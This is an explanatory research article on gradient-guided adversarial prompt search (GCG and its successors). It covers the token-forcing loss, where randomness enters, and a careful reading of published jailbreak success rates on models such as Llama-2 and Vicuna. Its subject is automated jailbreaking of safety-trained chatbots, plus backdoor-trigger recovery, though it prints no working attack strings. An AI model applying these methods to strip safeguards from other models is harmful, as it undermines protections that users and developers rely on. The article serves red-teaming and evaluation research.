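# Noise, exploration and convergence in gradient-guided search for adversarial prompts

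## What is being searched, and why is it hard?

Gradient-guided search for adversarial prompts is a family of methods for finding a short piece of text that pushes a language model towards an output the researcher has chosen. The text usually makes no sense to a person. The researcher defines a quantity that measures how unlikely the model is to produce the chosen output, and a program changes the text bit by bit to reduce that quantity. The word "adversarial" comes from machine-learning security, where people build inputs to make a model fail.

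These searches became widely known as a way to test safety training. Developers train chatbots to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that gets the model to produce content it would otherwise refuse. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) noted that people had mostly written jailbreaks by hand, with considerable effort. They introduced an automatic search, GCG (Greedy Coordinate Gradient), and most later searches are based on it.

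The same search methods have other uses. Auditors can look for inputs that set off hidden behaviour. In *GPT, But Backwards*, Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) recovered six backdoor triggers, secret inputs that switch on a planted response, from a deliberately poisoned model. In interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) applied GCG to reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during training, and searched for the answers with the highest and lowest scores. Emojis appeared often among the highest-scoring sequences. In *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023) started from a picture and searched for an eight-token prompt that would make an image generator draw something similar. The resulting prompts mix real words with gibberish. Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026), whose software framework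 *TROPT* collects these methods, argue that all such applications pose the same algorithmic problem, and that a method built for one can usually serve another once the researcher changes the quantity to minimise.

### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model reads text as tokens, which are often words or pieces of words, from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 has 151,936. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. In an illustrative example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Each token in a chatbot's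 reply therefore depends on everything before it: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's message and the reply so far.

The model first represents each token as a one-hot vector, a list of zeros as long as the vocabulary with a single 1 at that token's place. An embedding matrix turns this vector into a much shorter list of numbers, the token's embedding, which has 768 entries in the smallest GPT-2. Loyola Marymount University's *Introduction to Large Language Models* describes embeddings as points in a space where tokens with similar meanings lie close together. The model then transforms the embeddings, layer by layer, into one raw score (a logit) for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1.

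The search may change only the suffix, a short run of tokens placed after the prompt. Call the vocabulary V, the number of suffix positions n, the suffix x, and the tokens of the target output t₁ to tₘ. Let c(x) stand for everything the model reads before its reply, suffix included. The quantity to minimise is the negative log-probability of the target:

ℓ(x) = −[log p(t₁ | c(x)) + log p(t₂ | c(x), t₁) + … + log p(tₘ | c(x), t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)]

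and the search problem is to

minimise ℓ(x) over all x in Vⁿ,

where Vⁿ is the set of all suffixes of n tokens. *Claudini* (2026), a paper in which AI agents wrote new search algorithms, calls ℓ the token-forcing loss. It would be zero if the model were certain to produce the target, and it grows as the target becomes less likely.

Suppose the prompt is "Name a fruit." and the target is the odd but harmless reply "Blue umbrella", and suppose that each of the two words is one token. With no suffix, the model might give "Blue" a probability of 0.001 as the first token, and "umbrella" 0.02 after "Blue". The loss, with natural logarithms, is 6.9 + 3.9 = 10.8. A suffix that raised the two probabilities to 0.5 and 0.8 would bring the loss down to 0.9, and the model would then produce the whole target in four samples out of ten. (The numbers are invented.)

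In jailbreak tests the target is usually the opening of a compliant answer, because a model that has begun to comply tends to continue. The loss is therefore a proxy for the behaviour, and a suffix can reach a poorly chosen target without producing that behaviour. Zou and colleagues point out that if the target is only the first word of agreement, a suffix can succeed by changing the subject, for instance by asking for a joke. Researchers who want to study the search itself can avoid this problem by using random targets. *Claudini* drew ten tokens at random from the vocabulary and searched for a 15-token suffix that would force the model to output them. A random string has no meaning for a method to exploit, so the loss measures little besides the quality of the search. Because the suffix is longer than the target, a solution should exist, such as an instruction to repeat the string. For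 most other targets, the lowest achievable loss is unknown.

### Why not follow the gradient?

Engineers train neural networks by gradient descent. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, and each slope is the rate at which the loss changes as that number changes. The program moves all the numbers slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, computes the slopes again and repeats. The token-forcing loss has a gradient with respect to the suffix's embeddings, so it seems natural to improve a suffix the same way.

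GPT-2's vocabulary is a set of 50,257 isolated points in a 768-dimensional space, so a small step downhill from one of them almost always ends in the empty region between them. The vector there may have a lower loss, but nobody can type it. One remedy is to round to the nearest token after each step. If the step was short, rounding just returns the search to the token it started from, and Wen and colleagues describe how methods of this kind stagnate unless the step size is carefully tuned. A long step can reach a different token, but the slopes were measured at the starting point and may not be a good guide to the loss that far away.

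A researcher can also let the vectors move freely and convert them to real tokens later or not at all, an approach known as relaxation. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) used it to test how much the restriction to real tokens limits the search. With 20 free vectors, the small model Gemma-2-2B replied in German, as intended, on 29 of 30 prompts, while the paper's search over real tokens fell short. The result leaves open whether the token search missed a good suffix or whether no sequence of 20 real tokens works as well.

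GCG and its relatives keep the suffix as actual tokens throughout the search and use the gradient only to choose which tokens to try. The one-hot gradient gives every possible replacement a score. It is the derivative of the loss with respect to the vector that marks which token is at a position. The scores are estimates, so the program still has to run the model on a changed suffix (a candidate) to compute its true loss.

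Gradients are also not always available. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, classifies attacks partly by the attacker's knowledge and access. A researcher with white-box access has the model's weights and can compute any gradient, while one with black-box access can only send inputs and see the outputs, which may be text alone or may include some probabilities. *Black Box Adversarial Prompting for Foundation Models* (Maus, Wong and colleagues, 2023) still found, without gradients, four-token additions that made an image generator draw dogs when the rest of the prompt asked for a mountain. Most of the methods discussed here assume white-box access, which in practice means that the model's weights are public or the researcher works for its developer.

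### Why not try everything?

With a fairly small vocabulary of roughly 32,000 tokens, there are 32,000²⁰, or about 10⁹⁰, possible suffixes of 20 tokens. The number rises to about 10⁹⁴ with GPT-2's vocabulary and about 4 × 10¹⁰³ with Qwen-2.5's.

Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GCG on Gemma-3-12B, a mid-sized open model from Google, for 500 steps with 512 candidates each. These 256,000 loss evaluations took about an hour on one graphics card. At that pace, a complete search of the 10⁹⁰ suffixes would take about 5 × 10⁸⁴ hours. A complete search is feasible for a single token. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* scored every one-token answer in the vocabulary, but found it prohibitive to do the same for longer answers.

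A large number of candidates does not by itself make a search hopeless. Skapars and colleagues fed random token sequences to several models and tried to recover each sequence exactly from the model's output scores. On a tiny model with GPT-2's vocabulary, they recovered 98.5% of five-token inputs, each the only right answer among roughly 3 × 10²³ possible sequences, but only 13.6% of ten-token inputs. On the three-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5, which has a larger vocabulary, they recovered 42.4% at five tokens and none at ten. These percentages do not carry over to jailbreaks, because exact recovery is a stricter goal than finding any suffix with a low loss, and output scores carry more information than one target string. The results do show that a search can exploit structure in the loss, and that this quickly becomes less effective as the number of positions and the vocabulary grow.

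### Why not improve one token at a time?

The usual compromise is to start from some suffix and improve it by small changes. The suffix currently being changed is called the incumbent, and the smallest change is to replace one token. A 20-token incumbent has 20 × 31,999 neighbours that differ from it by one token, or about 640,000. That is far fewer than the 10⁹⁰ possible suffixes, but at Ben-Tov and Sharif's pace it would still take two and a half hours to evaluate them all to make a single improvement. Their entire GCG run evaluated fewer than 640,000 candidates.

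Even a search that evaluated the full neighbourhood at every step could get stuck at a single-swap local optimum, a suffix whose loss cannot be lowered by replacing any one token. Such a suffix may be far from the best one. The table below shows the loss of each of the nine possible suffixes in an invented case with two positions and a vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C.

| First token | Second token A | Second token B | Second token C |
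|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 2.0 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| **B** | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| **C** | 3.4 | 2.8 | 0.5 |

A single swap moves along a row or column. From AA, which has a loss of 2.0, the four possible swaps lead to losses of 3.1, 2.6, 2.9 and 3.4. All are worse, so AA is a single-swap local optimum, and a search that accepts only improvements stops there. The best suffix is CC, with a loss of 0.5, but reaching it directly from AA requires changing both tokens at once. A search that always takes the best improving swap ends at AA from three of the nine possible starts (AA, AB and BA) and at CC from the other six.

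Such traps are likely in language because tokens often work in combination. For example, a suffix might contain "good morning" when "guten Morgen" would serve the target better. Changing one word gives "guten morning" or "good Morgen", and either may do worse than the original.

Checking pairs of swaps would get the search out of AA, but at full scale it would take far too long. Twenty positions make 190 pairs, each with about a billion combinations of new tokens, or roughly 190 billion double swaps in total. At 256,000 evaluations an hour, checking them all once would take more than 80 years.

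The remaining option is to sample, which requires deciding which candidates to favor. Exploitation means following the best current estimate, as the search does when it takes the swap with the lowest loss. Exploration means trying changes that do not look best. In the table, a search that accepted a rise in loss from 2.0 to 2.6 could move from AA to AC and then reach a lower loss at CC. Exploration can also waste evaluations, since the best next swap from AB or BA leads back to AA.

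Maus and colleagues used a method that sets this balance by rule. It proposes changes only within a box around the incumbent. The box doubles in width after a run of successes and halves after a run of failures. When the box shrinks below a set size, the search abandons that incumbent and restarts elsewhere.

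## How does gradient-guided token search work, and where does chance enter?

A 20-token suffix has roughly 640,000 possible single-token swaps, but a search can practically test only a few hundred at each step. Gradient-guided methods select which swaps to test by estimating the effect of all of them at once. This estimation technique dates from 2017, and later methods differ mainly in how they check the estimates and how much randomness they use.

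### Estimating the effect of a swap

Suppose that position i of the suffix holds token a, and the search is considering token b instead. In the one-hot vector for that position, the swap lowers the entry for a from 1 to 0 and raises the entry for b from 0 to 1. Real text only ever produces zeros and ones, but the model's arithmetic works with any numbers, so the loss has a slope with respect to every entry. Write G(i, v) for the slope that belongs to token v at position i. If the slopes stayed constant over the whole swap, the loss would change by exactly G(i, b) − G(i, a). In general they do not, so this is only an approximation:

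ℓ(after the swap) − ℓ(before the swap) ≈ G(i, b) − G(i, a)

Mathematicians call it a first-order estimate, because it uses the slopes at the starting point and ignores how they change along the way.

The estimate takes little compute. Running the model from input to output (a forward pass) gives the loss, and working back through the same computation (a backward pass) gives all the slopes together, so one pass of each kind yields an estimate for each of the 640,000 swaps.

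Many papers write the same estimate with embeddings. Let E(v) be the embedding of token v, and let gᵢ be the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at position i. Then G(i, v) = E(v) · gᵢ, and the estimated change is

(E(b) − E(a)) · gᵢ,

where the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. The estimate depends on both the direction and the length of the jump from a to b. Take an invented case with embeddings of only two numbers, where a is at (1, 0) and the gradient is (0.5, −2). A nearby token at (1.2, 0.1) gets an estimated change of 0.1 − 0.2 = −0.1. A distant token at (−1, 2) gets −1 − 4 = −5. If the current loss is 3, the second estimate predicts a loss of −2, which is impossible, since the token-forcing loss is never below zero. The estimate can be badly wrong over long jumps, so most methods use it only to draw up a shortlist.

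The term G(i, a) is the same for every replacement at position i, so it affects the choice of which position to change but not the ranking of tokens within a position.

### From HotFlip to AutoPrompt

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao et al., 2017) used the estimate to fool a classifier that read news articles character by character and sorted them into four topics. To raise the loss on the correct topic, it picked the change with the largest estimated increase across all positions and characters. In one example, changing one letter in "mood" moved an article about Soweto from "World" (57% confidence) to "Sci/Tech" (95%).

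The method makes several changes using beam search, which carries forward a fixed number of partial solutions (here ten) instead of only the best one. It computes a fresh gradient after each change and ranks the partial solutions by the sum of the estimates for their changes. It succeeded on more than 90% of articles, even when the classifier had to be 90% confident in its wrong answer. The search involves no random draws, so the same article and classifier always lead to the same changes.

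In *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP*, Wallace, Feng and colleagues (2019) looked for short token sequences that push a model towards the same prediction whatever text follows. They averaged the gradient over a batch of examples and used it to shortlist the k tokens with the best estimated loss at each position. They then ran a beam search over the positions from left to right, ranking the results by measured loss on the batch. A three-word trigger found this way cut a classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. Because the gradient and the loss came from a batch, the choice of examples could affect which tokens the search picked.

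*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) tested what a language model already knows, without training it further, by turning each task into filling in a blank. For film reviews, the prompt consisted of the review, a few trigger tokens shared by all reviews, and a blank for the model to fill with a positive or negative word. Each update considers one trigger position, uses the first-order estimate to shortlist k replacements, runs the model on each of them and keeps the best. With the triggers this method found, the model RoBERTa classified 91.4% of test reviews correctly, compared with 85.2% for a prompt the researchers wrote by hand.

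Shin and colleagues used one batch of examples to shortlist tokens and a separate batch to test them, which makes the search less likely to keep a token that happens to suit only the first batch. They also checked the prompt on held-out data after every iteration and returned the best one from the whole search.

### One step of GCG

Zou and colleagues describe GCG as a simple extension of AutoPrompt. Instead of testing every single-token swap, each step does the following:

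1. Run one forward and one backward pass on the incumbent to get the one-hot gradient at every position.
2. At each position, list the k tokens with the most negative gradient.
3. Create B candidates. For each one, copy the incumbent, choose a position at random, and replace its token with one chosen at random from that position's list.
4. Run the model on every candidate to measure its true loss.
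5. Make the candidate with the lowest loss the new incumbent.

AutoPrompt chooses one position in advance and tests replacements only there, while GCG spreads its candidates over all positions. Step 3 picks a position uniformly at random and a token uniformly at random from that position's list, so the token with the best estimate is as likely to be picked as the one ranked last.

GCG uses the gradient only to produce the lists. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) therefore replaced the true gradient with a predicted one and left the rest of GCG unchanged. Step 4 takes most of the computation. *Accelerating Greedy Coordinate Gradient and General Prompt Optimization via Probe Sampling* (2024) identified the B forward passes as the most time-consuming part and looked for a way to reduce the computation they require.

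In their main comparison, Zou and colleagues used 20 positions, k = 256, B = 512 and 500 steps. The lists then contain 20 × 256 = 5,120 possible swaps. Each draw has a 1 in 5,120 chance of picking any given swap, so the probability that a step tests that swap at least once is

1 − (1 − 1/5,120)⁵¹² ≈ 9.5%.

A very good swap can therefore be on the list and still go untested in about nine steps out of ten. Because the draws are independent, some of them repeat, and a step tests about 487 different swaps on average. (Drawing without repeats would raise the probability to exactly 10%.)

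Coverage depends on suffix length. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) kept k = 256 and B = 512 but used a ten-token suffix. The shorter suffix halves the number of listed swaps and raises the chance of testing any given one to about 18%.

Software can also reduce the number of candidates. By default, Gray Swan AI's *nanoGCG*, an open-source implementation, discards any candidate whose tokens change when converted to text and back. Such a candidate would be useless to someone who can only type text, because the model would receive different tokens from those the search tested.

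### Why the loss can rise

The word "greedy" suggests a search that only ever improves, but the published algorithm does not work that way. Step 5 sets

x ← x⁽ᵇ*⁾, where b* is the candidate b from 1 to B with the lowest ℓ(x⁽ᵇ⁾).

This rule does not use the incumbent's loss, so if all B candidates are worse than the incumbent, GCG still moves to the best of them and the loss goes up.

The invented table of nine suffixes in the previous section shows the effect of this rule. If the search tests all four swaps at every step, it escapes from AA through AC to CC, the best suffix in the table. But the rule also forces it to leave CC, and the best neighbour is AC, so the search then alternates between AC and CC for as long as it runs.

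How often the loss rises depends on how many of the listed swaps would lower it. If m of the 5,120 swaps would, a step draws at least one of them with probability 1 − (1 − m/5,120)⁵¹², which is over 99% when m is 50 and about 63% when m is 10. The loss should rarely rise early in a search, when improvements are usually easy to find, but often near a single-swap local optimum.

The published algorithm does not remove the current token from the list of replacements for its position, so a candidate can be an exact copy of the current prompt. The loss cannot rise in a step that draws such a copy. If the current token were on the list at all 20 positions, about 87% of steps would draw at least one copy. Two implementations of the published steps could therefore behave quite differently near a local optimum if only one discards copies.

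Some later papers use the name GCG for searches that never accept a higher loss. In *Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026), the search keeps its current token sequence unless a candidate improves on it. Skapars and colleagues recovered hidden inputs with a version that tests candidates one at a time and adopts each improvement immediately, so a single gradient can lead to several swaps. A result for "GCG" is hard to interpret without knowing which acceptance rule the search used.

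When the loss can rise from one step to the next, the final suffix may not be the best one the search found. The published algorithm returns the final suffix, while *nanoGCG* records the loss and suffix at every step and returns the suffix with the lowest loss.

### Where chance enters

**The starting suffix.** Some searches begin from a random sequence. *ADAPT* (2026), which looks for text that strongly activates a chosen feature inside a model, describes GCG as starting this way. Others use a fixed start. *nanoGCG* begins by default with the letter x repeated 20 times, and Wallace and colleagues repeated the word "the". A fixed start makes runs easier to compare, but the result may depend on the start chosen. Wallace and colleagues found that more elaborate starting sequences performed about as well as the repeated "the" for their triggers.

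A run of 500 steps with 512 candidates per step makes 256,000 random choices of a position and a token. These choices can make two runs diverge even if both start with the same suffix. Once their current suffixes differ, the runs compute different gradients and draw tokens from different lists. Setting the random seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices, makes the draws repeatable. *nanoGCG* sets no seed by default.

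The designer chooses how much chance the search involves. *Elicitation without Backpropagation* used a vocabulary of only two symbols and tested the symbol ranked higher by the gradient at every position where it differed from the current one. That search was deterministic after its random starting prompt.

A researcher who wants one suffix that works with many prompts has to decide which prompts to use at each step. Zou and colleagues began with one prompt and added the next only after the suffix succeeded on all those already in use. At every step they summed the gradients and losses of all the active prompts, so they did not sample prompts. The loss can still jump when a new prompt enters the sum, because the search is then minimising a different quantity.

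Zhang and Wei (2024), in *Boosting Jailbreak Attack with Momentum*, went through the prompts one at a time in a fixed order, so each gradient reflected only part of the task. *The Safety Operator* (2026), which searches for tokens that strengthen a written safety instruction, randomly samples a new mini-batch of harmful and harmless queries at every iteration.

Zhang and Wei's experiments illustrate how much results can vary. They first ran ordinary GCG separately on each of 100 requests to the open chatbot Vicuna-7B, and repeated this with five random seeds. The attack success rate averaged 75.0%, with a standard deviation of 1.2 percentage points. They then divided the requests into five groups of 20, searched for one shared suffix per group, and tested each suffix on all 100 requests. The success rate averaged 38.1%, with a standard deviation of 8.7 points.

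Each result in the first experiment averages over 100 separate searches, so good and bad luck largely cancel out, while each result in the second depends on a single suffix. The five groups also differed in both their prompts and random draws. For these reasons, the results don't show that the choice of prompts causes seven times as much variation as the random draws. The second experiment does show that judging a method by one shared suffix is risky. Zhang and Wei's own method adds momentum, a running average of past gradients, and its best setting raised the average from 38.1% to 48.6%. The standard deviation of those five runs was 15 points, so the improvement could easily be luck.

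### How this differs from stochastic gradient descent

Treating GCG as a form of stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks, is misleading when the search has a single fixed prompt. Zhang and Wei treat it this way, and *The Resurgence of GCG Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes it in similar terms.

In training, the loss is an average over a huge number of examples. Computing its full gradient would take too long, so the program computes the gradient on a small random batch and takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss on that batch. The method is called "stochastic" because the batch gradient is a noisy estimate of the full gradient.

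With one prompt and one target, GCG computes the gradient from all the data rather than a sample. Apart from rounding error, the gradient is therefore the exact slope of the loss at the current prompt, and computing it again gives the same answer. It can still be a poor guide to the effect of swapping a whole token. Chance enters only when the program then draws candidates from the lists. The search also has no step size to reduce, because the smallest possible move replaces an entire token. Mathematical results about stochastic gradient descent that rely on noisy gradients and small steps therefore do not apply to GCG.

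The comparison fits better when the search samples its prompts, as *The Safety Operator* does. The gradient is then noisy in the same sense as in training, and the measured losses are noisy too. A candidate can be selected because it suits that step's mini-batch, yet do worse on the full set of queries.

### The 2023 comparison

Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt and with two methods based on relaxation, PEZ and GBDA. In one test, the model had to output an exact string. In the other, it had to make a reasonable attempt to comply with a request it was meant to refuse. The table shows each method's success rate, as a percentage, when searching for a separate prompt for each of 100 strings or requests.

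| Method | Exact string, Vicuna-7B | Exact string, Llama-2-7B-Chat | Request, Vicuna-7B | Request, Llama-2-7B-Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 88 | 57 | 99 | 56 |
| AutoPrompt | 25 | 3 | 95 | 45 |
| PEZ | 0 | 0 | 11 | 0 |
| GBDA | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

These models are now several years old, and the figures matter mainly because they explain why later work built on GCG. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) still uses a GCG-style search as its basic component and changes only how it combines several short runs.

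The exact-string test is more informative about search quality, because many different replies can count as complying with a request but only one string counts as a match. On Vicuna, GCG beat AutoPrompt by 63 percentage points on exact strings and only 4 on requests. The published table doesn't report variation between repeated runs, but with 100 strings, a 63-point gap is far too large to be luck.

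GCG and AutoPrompt used the same number of candidates per step, the same k and the same number of steps. Zou and colleagues called the difference between them "seemingly minor" and were surprised by the size of its effect, which they did not explain in detail. A likely reason is that useful swaps are unevenly distributed across positions. Suppose only two of the 20 positions have any swaps that lower the loss, and each has 50 of them on its list. A search that chooses one position at random finds an improvement in one step out of ten, however many tokens it tests there. GCG tests about 26 candidates at every position, so it would almost never miss all 100 useful swaps.

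Repeated candidates may also have contributed. AutoPrompt changes only one position per step, so a list of 256 tokens gives it at most 256 different candidates. If it ran with exactly the stated settings, at least half of its 512 trials per step were repeats, while GCG tested about 487 different swaps with the same amount of computation.

*Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* (2024) offers some evidence that positions differ in how likely a swap is to help. It examined 1,000 iterations of GCG and found that the winning swap usually replaced a token whose own gradient, G(i, a), was positive. By the first-order estimate, removing such a token should by itself lower the loss. HotFlip included this term when comparing positions, but GCG leaves it out and gives every position the same chance of being chosen. This keeps the search from relying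 entirely on one bad position, but it also means that many trials are made where an improvement is unlikely.

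## How much does the gradient help?

Since GCG uses the gradient only to fill its lists, researchers can measure how much the gradient helps by filling the lists another way and checking how much worse the results get. The few published tests of this kind suggest that the gradient matters less than the method's name implies, at least when the search can run many evaluations.

### Why the estimate misleads

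The first-order estimate assumes constant slopes, but real losses curve. Suppose that, in one particular direction from the current token, the loss at distance s is

ℓ(s) = 3 − 4s + 5s²,

and that three tokens happen to lie in that direction. (The numbers are invented.)

| Distance of token | Estimated change in loss | True change in loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.60 |
| 0.5 | −2.0 | −0.75 |
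| 1.0 | −4.0 | +1.00 |

The estimate ranks the farthest token first, and that token is the only one of the three that makes the loss worse. The error here is 5s², so doubling the distance quadruples it.

A shortlist also tends to favour tokens far from the current one, for which the gradient's estimates are least reliable. If two tokens lie in the same downhill direction and one is twice as far away, its estimated improvement is twice as large.

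In *Faster-GCG*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) tested how well the gradient-based estimates match the measured loss. They optimised a suffix of a single token for 100 steps. At every tenth step they took the 64 tokens with the best estimates, ran the model on each, and compared the ranking by estimate with the ranking by measured loss. On a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation, the agreement over all 640 pairs of estimate and measured loss was 0.044, a level that two unrelated rankings would often reach by chance.

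This doesn't show that the gradient is useless, because the test covers only tokens that had already made the shortlist, the top 0.2% of a 32,000-token vocabulary. The gradient may be good at selecting that shortlist even if it is poor at ranking the tokens within it. The test also doesn't measure whether the gradient can identify promising positions, since a one-token suffix has only one position.

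### Three repairs to GCG

Li and colleagues attribute GCG's slowness to three causes. The gradient gives poor estimates for distant tokens. GCG samples uniformly from the lists, ignoring any information the ranking contains. It also keeps no record of the suffixes it has tried, so it sometimes tests the same one again. In five test cases, about 6% of its evaluations were repeats.

Their method, Faster-GCG, has a remedy for each. To deal with the poor estimates, it adds a penalty for distance:

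score(i, v) = G(i, v) + λ‖E(v) − E(a)‖,

where a is the current token at position i, the double bars stand for straight-line distance, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Lower scores are better. This is a crude correction, because the penalty grows in proportion to distance while the error in the example grows with its square. No value of λ would put the best of the three tokens, the middle one, in first place. A small λ leaves the farthest token on top, and a large one moves the nearest there. The penalty can still help when it compares tokens that lie in different directions, since a distant token now needs a steep slope to rank well.

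With the penalty, the agreement between the two rankings rose from 0.044 to 0.285. Part of that gain may come from favoring nearby tokens rather than from the gradient. Swapping in a nearby token tends to change the loss less, so if most swaps on the list make the loss worse, nearby tokens will tend to rank near the top. Ranking the tokens by distance alone would test this explanation, but Li and colleagues compared only the gradient with and without the penalty.

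Faster-GCG's other two remedies are simpler. It samples tokens near the top of each list more often, with a temperature controlling how much more often, and it stores every suffix it has tested so that it can discard repeats.

Li and colleagues claim that Faster-GCG needs 64 candidates a step, or 32,000 evaluations in total, to do as well as GCG with its original 256,000. The table gives their results for 100 requests to Llama-2-7B. The loss is the lowest each search reached, averaged over the requests, and the success rate is an average score from two automated judges.

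| Method | Evaluations | Loss | Success rate | Time per search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 32,000 | 0.350 | 58.2% | 7 min |
| Faster-GCG | 32,000 | 0.268 | 66.0% | 7 min |
| GCG | 256,000 | 0.247 | 65.5% | 49 min |
| Faster-GCG | 256,000 | 0.244 | 67.2% | 49 min |

The claim rests on the two middle rows, where the success rates are about equal and the search with the smaller budget ends with a slightly higher loss. However, cutting plain GCG's budget to an eighth lowered its success rate by only about seven points, and with the full budget the two methods perform almost equally well. Better proposals seem to matter mainly when evaluations are scarce, because a search that can test 512 swaps a step will usually find a good one even from a mediocre list.

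The gap in loss is 0.082 at 32,000 evaluations and 0.003 at 256,000. The gap at the smaller budget is unlikely to be due to chance. Li and colleagues repeated one variant of their method three times on ten requests, and the average loss had a standard deviation of 0.020, which corresponds to about 0.006 for 100 requests.

Across five open models, the most recent from February 2026, Faster-GCG raised the average success rate from 65.8% to 69.5% at the smaller budget. The 78.1% reported in the paper's abstract is for a variant, Faster-GCG++, which doubles the suffix to 40 tokens and can also place it before the request. Most of the increase to 78.1% therefore comes from changing the problem rather than from searching better.

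Li and colleagues also removed the remedies one at a time, again on Llama-2-7B with 64 candidates per step. Without the distance penalty, the loss was 0.347, almost the same as plain GCG's 0.350. This fits the measured agreement of 0.044, since favouring the top of an uninformative ranking should not lower the loss. With the penalty but uniform draws, the loss was 0.309.

Removing the record of tested suffixes did the most damage, raising the loss to 0.563, far worse than plain GCG. This is probably because a search that favours the same few tokens at every visit keeps proposing the same suffixes, and can end up alternating between two incumbents, as happened with AC and CC in the table of nine suffixes. The record prevents this by excluding suffixes already tested. It saves few evaluations in plain GCG, where only about 6% are repeats, but it becomes essential once the draws are concentrated.

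### Which position to change

Li and colleagues changed how the search picks tokens but kept the choice of position uniform. *Exploiting the Index Gradients for Optimization-Based Jailbreaking on Large Language Models* changed how the search picks positions and left the choice of token alone. As described earlier, GCG's winning swaps usually replace a token whose own gradient, G(i, a), is positive, a pattern the paper calls the "indirect effect". Its method, MAGIC, changes only positions where G(i, a) is positive. MAGIC therefore uses the term that GCG leaves out when choosing positions, but only its sign.

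MAGIC also changes several tokens at once. If j positions pass the test, each candidate replaces tokens at about √j of them, for example three positions out of nine. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, MAGIC succeeded on 74% of requests, compared with 54% for GCG. (The 74% is from the paper's tables, but its introduction gives 80%.) MAGIC needed 334 steps on average instead of 510, and each step took the same time for both methods, so the search finished about one and a half times as fast.

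These percentages correspond to 37 and 27 successes out of 50. Chance could produce a gap that large, but not easily. GCG already succeeded at least 92% of the time on the three other models, which left little room for improvement.

The result also does not isolate the effect of the position test. An earlier variant, I-GCG, changes several tokens at once by combining good candidates, without the position test. Its success rate was 72%, one success fewer than MAGIC. Most of MAGIC's gain in success could therefore come from larger changes to the suffix, which can reach combinations that no single swap leads to. I-GCG needed more steps than MAGIC, 418 on average, and extra loss evaluations to combine its candidates, so the position test may still save time.

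### Taking the gradient away

"Random search" can refer to two very different procedures, and people easily confuse them when asking whether the gradient is needed. The table compares both with GCG.

| Procedure | Source of the changes | Use of measured losses |
|---|---|---|
| Random suffix, no search | Tokens drawn once at random | None |
| Random proposals | Random swaps in the incumbent | The best candidate becomes the new incumbent |
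| Gradient proposals (GCG) | Swaps drawn from gradient-based lists | The best candidate becomes the new incumbent |

If random suffixes do badly, the search matters. Only a comparison between the last two procedures can show what the gradient adds.

Random proposals can do surprisingly well because the search tests so many of them. Suppose that one swap in 1,000 would lower the loss. A step with 512 random candidates then finds an improvement about 40% of the time. If the gradient's lists were ten times richer, with one useful swap in 100, a step would succeed 99% of the time. That is a real advantage, but two and a half times as many random steps would make up for it. Early in a search, when perhaps one swap in 20 helps, both kinds of step almost always find an improvement, and better lists can only make the improvement larger. (These proportions are invented too.)

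#### Random local search on Llama-2

*Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026) presents RAILS (Random Iterative Local Search), a complete method built around random proposals. It needs the model's output scores but not its weights. At each step, RAILS makes random token swaps in the incumbent, measures the loss of every candidate and moves to the best one. Like GCG, it moves even if the best candidate is worse than the incumbent.

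In their most informative test, Nurlanov and colleagues reduced the method to this basic loop and compared it with GCG on Llama-2-7B. Both searches used 20-token suffixes, about 250,000 loss evaluations and one final suffix per request. The random search succeeded on 42 ± 4% of requests and GCG on 45 ± 5%. The comparison slightly favours GCG because it leaves out the backward pass GCG runs at each step, but that pass adds little computation to the hundreds of forward passes.

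Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that simple local search lowers the loss as effectively as gradient-based search, but their data support only the weaker claim that any advantage from the gradient was too small for this test to detect. With spreads of four and five points, GCG could be several points better than local search or slightly worse. The test also compares success rates, which depend on the loss only indirectly.

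The full version of RAILS reached 80 ± 2%, compared with 45% for GCG. Almost all of the difference comes from how RAILS selects suffixes after the search, rather than from the random search itself. RAILS stores every candidate it evaluates, along with its loss. At the end, it takes the 50 candidates with the lowest loss and adds 50 more by picking iterations at random and taking the best suffix from each. The model then answers with each of these 100 suffixes, and a classifier checks whether the complete answer counts as a success. Up to 20 of the suffixes that pass go on to the final test, where a separate classifier judges the answers.

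Allowing only one suffix in the final test lowered the result from 80% to 78%, so the extra attempts contributed little. RAILS also uses a modified loss that makes the search get each target token right before working on the next, and removing this loss lowered the result to 77%. Selection from the history must therefore account for most of the rise from 42%.

GCG did not get this help, although it also evaluates a quarter of a million candidates, which a researcher could store and screen in the same way. Until someone runs that comparison, the 80% is evidence for screening candidates by their actual effect, but only weak evidence about how much the gradient helps.

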